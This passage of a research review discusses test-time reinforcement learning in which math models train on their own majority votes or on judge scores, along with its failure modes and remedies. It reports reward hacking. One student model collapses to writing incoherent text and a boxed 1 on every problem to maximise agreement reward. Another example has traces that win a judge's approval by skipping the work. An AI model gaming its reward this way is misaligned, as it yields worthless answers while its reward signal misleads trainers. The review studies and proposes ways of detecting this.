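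The labels also improved during training. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on AMC, the final accuracy of its single traces was more than 20 points above that of the original model's majority vote. A student that only learned to copy its first votes could not have exceeded their accuracy. On MATH-500, the 7B model's learning curve came close to that of a copy trained on the same questions with the true answers.

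Training helped less on harder questions. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into its five difficulty levels and trained the 1.5B model on each separately. It gained 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. They attribute the smaller gain to the model's lack of prior knowledge. They also found that an unsuitable sampling temperature or batch size could make training on AIME fail altogether.

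### Mostly correct rewards from mostly wrong labels

At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on only 37% of the problems. Yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call the reason a "lucky hit". When the label is wrong, a trace with some *other* wrong answer fails to match it and earns nothing, which is what it deserves. Only two groups of traces get the wrong reward: those that match the wrong label and those that are right. If their shares are $w$ and $c$, the fraction of correct rewards on that question is

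$$1 - w - c.$$

Both shares are small because the model's answers are scattered. Before training, the most common answer accounted for only 16.6% of the model's traces on average. The reported figures are also consistent with each other. The 37% of problems with a correct label have no reward errors, so all the errors are in the other 63%, where they affect about 13% of the traces.

The 92% is less reassuring than it sounds, because the untrained model was right in only 12.9% of its attempts at these problems. A rule that marked every trace wrong would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. On a mislabelled question, the right answer gets the same penalty as wrong answers that don't match the label, and only wrong answers that match it are rewarded. Correctly penalising other wrong answers therefore can't make the right answer more likely on that question. Any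 improvement there has to come from what the model learns on other questions, or from habits that help on all of them.

The protection also weakens as answers converge. In the invented example, the fraction of correctly marked traces falls from 44% to 5%. In the AIME run, label accuracy rarely rose above 50%, and reward accuracy dropped from 92% but stayed above 75%. If label accuracy was 50% when reward accuracy was 75%, half the traces on mislabelled problems were getting the wrong reward, compared with 13% at the start. Once every trace gives the same wrong answer, every reward on the question is wrong. GRPO then stops making updates from that question because all the rewards are equal, so the mistake remains.

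### A student that answers 1 to everything

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran the loop on larger training sets and tested the student on different problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on votes among 32 traces per question. They used RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each trace's reward with the average reward of the other traces in its group. They scored the model by its average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

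With 12,000 MATH problems or 919 older AIME problems as the training set, training on majority votes worked about as well as training on true answers. On the third set, DAPO, which has 17,398 mostly harder competition problems, the student at first improved as fast as a copy trained on true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the copy's final performance, and then its accuracy collapsed while the copy kept improving. Training on MATH for more than two passes led to a similar collapse, as did training a second model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on DAPO.

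The reward, which measures agreement with the majority answer, jumped just as accuracy fell. So did the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's token probabilities have moved from the original model's. After 1,200 steps, the student answered every problem with some incoherent text followed by a boxed 1.

Ending every trace in 1 earns the maximum reward, because every trace then matches the majority and the vote passes any threshold on every question. A trainer can't tell from a rising reward alone that this is happening, since agreement also grows when a student improves. The same answer winning on unrelated questions is a clear sign, and a trainer can check for it without an answer key.

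The size of the training set may explain why Zuo and colleagues did not run into this. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the student was soon giving a consistent answer to nearly every problem, the rewards stopped varying, and accuracy held steady. They conjecture that a large set keeps supplying questions on which the student's answers still vary, so a shortcut that works on all of them keeps earning reward.

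They tried three ways to prevent the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** A labelled sample of 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, was enough to find the peak, which came at nearly the same step on every test set.
- **Fixing the labels.** They took votes from the original model once, stored them, and trained on those. Accuracy was similar to that with moving labels, and training stayed stable. This cuts the loop, because answering 1 earns nothing unless 1 was the original majority. Labels that were wrong at the start stay wrong.
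- **Keeping only easy questions.** They selected the third of DAPO on which the original model's votes agreed most. Three passes over this subset brought no collapse, and the student did about as well as one trained on the whole of DAPO with true answers.

The last of these is effectively a vote-share threshold, applied before training could inflate the shares. Shafayat and colleagues also tried training on the third of problems that the original model most often got right, though selecting them requires an answer key. The agreement reward in that run quickly settled around 0.9, which probably left the student little to learn from, and they acknowledge that longer training might still end in collapse.

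### Right answers that disappear from the samples

A student that answers 1 to every problem is easy to spot. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, looked for less obvious damage to a student's answers on individual problems. They ran TTRL on three models and four mathematics benchmarks and recorded, for each problem, how many traces were right and whether the majority answer had changed since the previous step. The *flip rate*, the fraction of problems whose majority answer changed, can be computed without an answer key.

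The clearest decline came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500. On problems the model ended up getting wrong, the right answer won about 58% of the early votes and almost none in the final third of training. It appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after the flip rate had fallen. Selecting problems by their bad outcome guarantees some decline, but not one this large. The paper calls the early period, when the right answer can still win, the extinction window. It lasted for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on AIME. After this window, a judge would hardly help either, because the samples contain so few right traces.

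The flip rate peaked and fell before test accuracy visibly dropped, so its fall can serve as a limited early warning. But flips also stop when a student settles on the right answer. A falling flip rate means that the labels are becoming hard to change, whether or not they are wrong.

It is harder to say how much damage the loop did, because the paper's headline comparison uses a stricter definition of improvement than of decline. The paper reports that 21.6% of problems "degraded" and only 0.7% were "learned", a ratio of 31 to 1. A problem counts as degraded if accuracy on it starts at 50% or more and falls by over 20 points. To count as learned, it must rise from below 15% to at least 50%, so a rise from 30% to 90% counts as neither.

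The figures for Llama on MATH-500 are also inconsistent. Accuracy fell by an average of 63 points on the 53.8% of problems that degraded. That alone would lower overall accuracy by 34 points, and hardly any problems improved enough to offset it. Yet the paper reports that overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. It argues that the average hides the damage, but an average over the same problems would have fallen after a loss that large. Perhaps the 52.1% comes from an earlier checkpoint than the problem-by-problem count.

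The comparison between models is more believable. On MATH-500, 13.8% of problems degraded for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which was already reliable on most of them. Llama also showed little degradation on AIME 2025, because it got almost nothing right to begin with. The loop seems to do the most harm where a model is often right but not reliably so.

### A judge stays fixed while the student moves

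Replacing the vote with a judge removes this loop, since training the student does not change the judge. Training can still collapse, and in the collapsed runs reported by Shen and colleagues, the judge's scores went up.

Majority voting can label the same trace wrong in one round and right in the next, because the label depends on which final answer the student currently gives most often. A fixed teacher model gives a trace the same score in every round, apart from sampling noise. Training still changes which traces the student writes, steering it towards those the teacher scores highly, whether or not they deserve those scores.

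In another invented example, a judge accepts 40% of honest attempts at hard questions, but 90% of traces that skip the work and confidently assert a conclusion. At first only 1% of the student's traces are of the second kind, so testing the judge on a sample of the student's traces would barely reveal this weakness. If training triples the odds of such traces each round, they make up 3% of traces after one round, 21% after three and 45% after four. The judge's overall error rates from the first test no longer apply, even though the judge hasn't changed, because the student now writes a different mix of traces.

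The two failures therefore need different checks. To catch a drifting vote, a trainer can store the original model's answers and measure how far the current majority answers have moved from them. To check a judge, someone has to grade new traces by hand at intervals or compare the judge's verdicts with those of a different judge. A small labelled test set can reveal both failures, but the reward curve can't, because it goes up as the student fails.

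Shen and colleagues' own remedy was to keep some true answers in the training mix. Their loss is a weighted average,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{judge}} + \rho\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reranker}}, \qquad \lambda+\mu+\rho = 1,$$

with true-answer rewards on the labelled questions and the other two on unlabelled ones. They report that the true answers steadied the judge's reward. The likely reason is that a trace written only to please the judge earns little or nothing on a labelled question.

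### Checking the votes with a tool

A vote can also use evidence that does not depend on the student's own answers. In the method of Liao and colleagues, a second model rewrites each trace's calculations as a short Python program, and an interpreter runs it. If the output matches the trace's answer, that trace counts as several votes, five in the best setting. The student then trains on the answer that wins the weighted vote.

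This method beat plain TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark tested, usually by one to five points. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8%, a gain of one and a half problems out of 30, averaged over 16 evaluations. The model that wrote the programs had only 1.5 billion parameters and was very poor at AIME. Its verdicts without the interpreter raised accuracy to 18.3%, so running the code accounted for about half of the gain.

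The checks were right only 73% of the time, which is why extra votes worked better than discarding every trace that failed. With a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier, the labels became less stable than under plain voting. The check should also tend to miss errors where a trace misreads the problem and the program copies the misreading, because the interpreter will then confirm the wrong answer.

The largest effect was on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The base model solved 52.1% of them. Training on its own majority votes with plain TTRL lowered this to 48.6%. When a logic solver checked the solutions instead, accuracy reached 78.5%. The solver tests whether an answer fits the puzzle's statements, which is a far stronger check than redoing a trace's arithmetic.

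### Weighing the votes differently

Two other remedies use only the student's own traces. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) replaces the vote count with a measure of mutual support. Traces support each other only if they share an answer, and the support is stronger if their reasoning uses similar wording and the student wrote both with high token probabilities. The method starts from the ordinary vote and repeatedly shifts weight towards the group with the most support. That group's answer becomes the label, each trace in it earns a graded reward, and questions with loosely connected groups count for less in the loss.

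Mehrish and Vascon work out when this can rescue a right answer that has lost the vote. If $n$ right traces support each other with average strength $c_r$, and $m$ wrong ones with strength $c_w$, the right group wins when

$$\frac{c_r}{c_w} > \frac{m-1}{n-1}.$$

For 8 right traces to prevail over 24 wrong ones, the right group needs 3.3 times the support. With the paper's settings, similar wording can supply a ratio of at most 1.8, since it moves the support between two agreeing traces only from 0.55 to 1. The rest has to come from confidence. The confidence gap that the paper measured multiplies the requirement by 0.29, bringing it to just under 1. If the student is more confident in its wrong traces, the requirement rises instead. Training on a wrong label makes the traces that reach it more probable, so confidence may be least able to rescue the right answer late in the loop, when the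 student needs it most.

Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, with three runs each, CoRE raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 points over the untrained models, and plain voting raised it by 20.4. CoRE was ahead in 27 combinations, behind in 13 and level in two. It did best against voting on the two hardest levels of MATH-500, where it won in 13 of 14 cases, but on the full MATH-500 it beat voting for only one of seven models. In the three runs whose learning curves the paper shows, CoRE reached voting's final accuracy in 54% to 70% fewer steps.

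Weiqin Wang, Yile Wang and colleagues (2025) describe SCOPE in a paper that is also called *Beyond Majority Voting* but is separate from the SR-TTRL paper. SCOPE weights each vote by the student's average confidence over the steps of the trace. It then divides the traces into subgroups and labels each subgroup with the winner of a weighted vote in a random sample of all the traces. On a question like problem B, where 5 votes lead 4, the runner-up will win in some of these samples, so traces with different answers can be rewarded. SCOPE's protection, like the lucky hits, depends on the traces still giving different answers. If one answer has 92% of the votes, nearly every subgroup gets the same label and SCOPE behaves like plain voting.

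SCOPE raised the average over four benchmarks by 1.8 to 4.4 points compared with TTRL, depending on the model. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy went from 27.4% to 31.0% on AIME 2025 and from 68.6% to 74.1% on AMC. Llama 3.1 8B lost 1.3 points on MATH-500.

Lin and colleagues tested SCOPE against a remedy of their own, TTRL-Guard, which acts on the flip rate. While a problem's majority answer keeps changing, TTRL-Guard shrinks the updates and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Once a contested problem has settled, it skips most of the updates. These are the average accuracies on four benchmarks:

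| Method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 24.1% | 42.3% | 57.6% |
| SCOPE | 29.6% | 42.0% | 59.5% |
| TTRL-Guard | 29.2% | 45.5% | 59.7% |

On MATH-500, TTRL-Guard cut the share of problems on which Llama got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%, and final accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 52.1% for TTRL. But Zuo and colleagues had reached 61.6% using plain TTRL with the same model and benchmark. They trained for 10 episodes, while Lin and colleagues trained for 30 epochs in the TTRL-Guard experiments. A shorter run might have avoided some of the damage that TTRL-Guard repaired.
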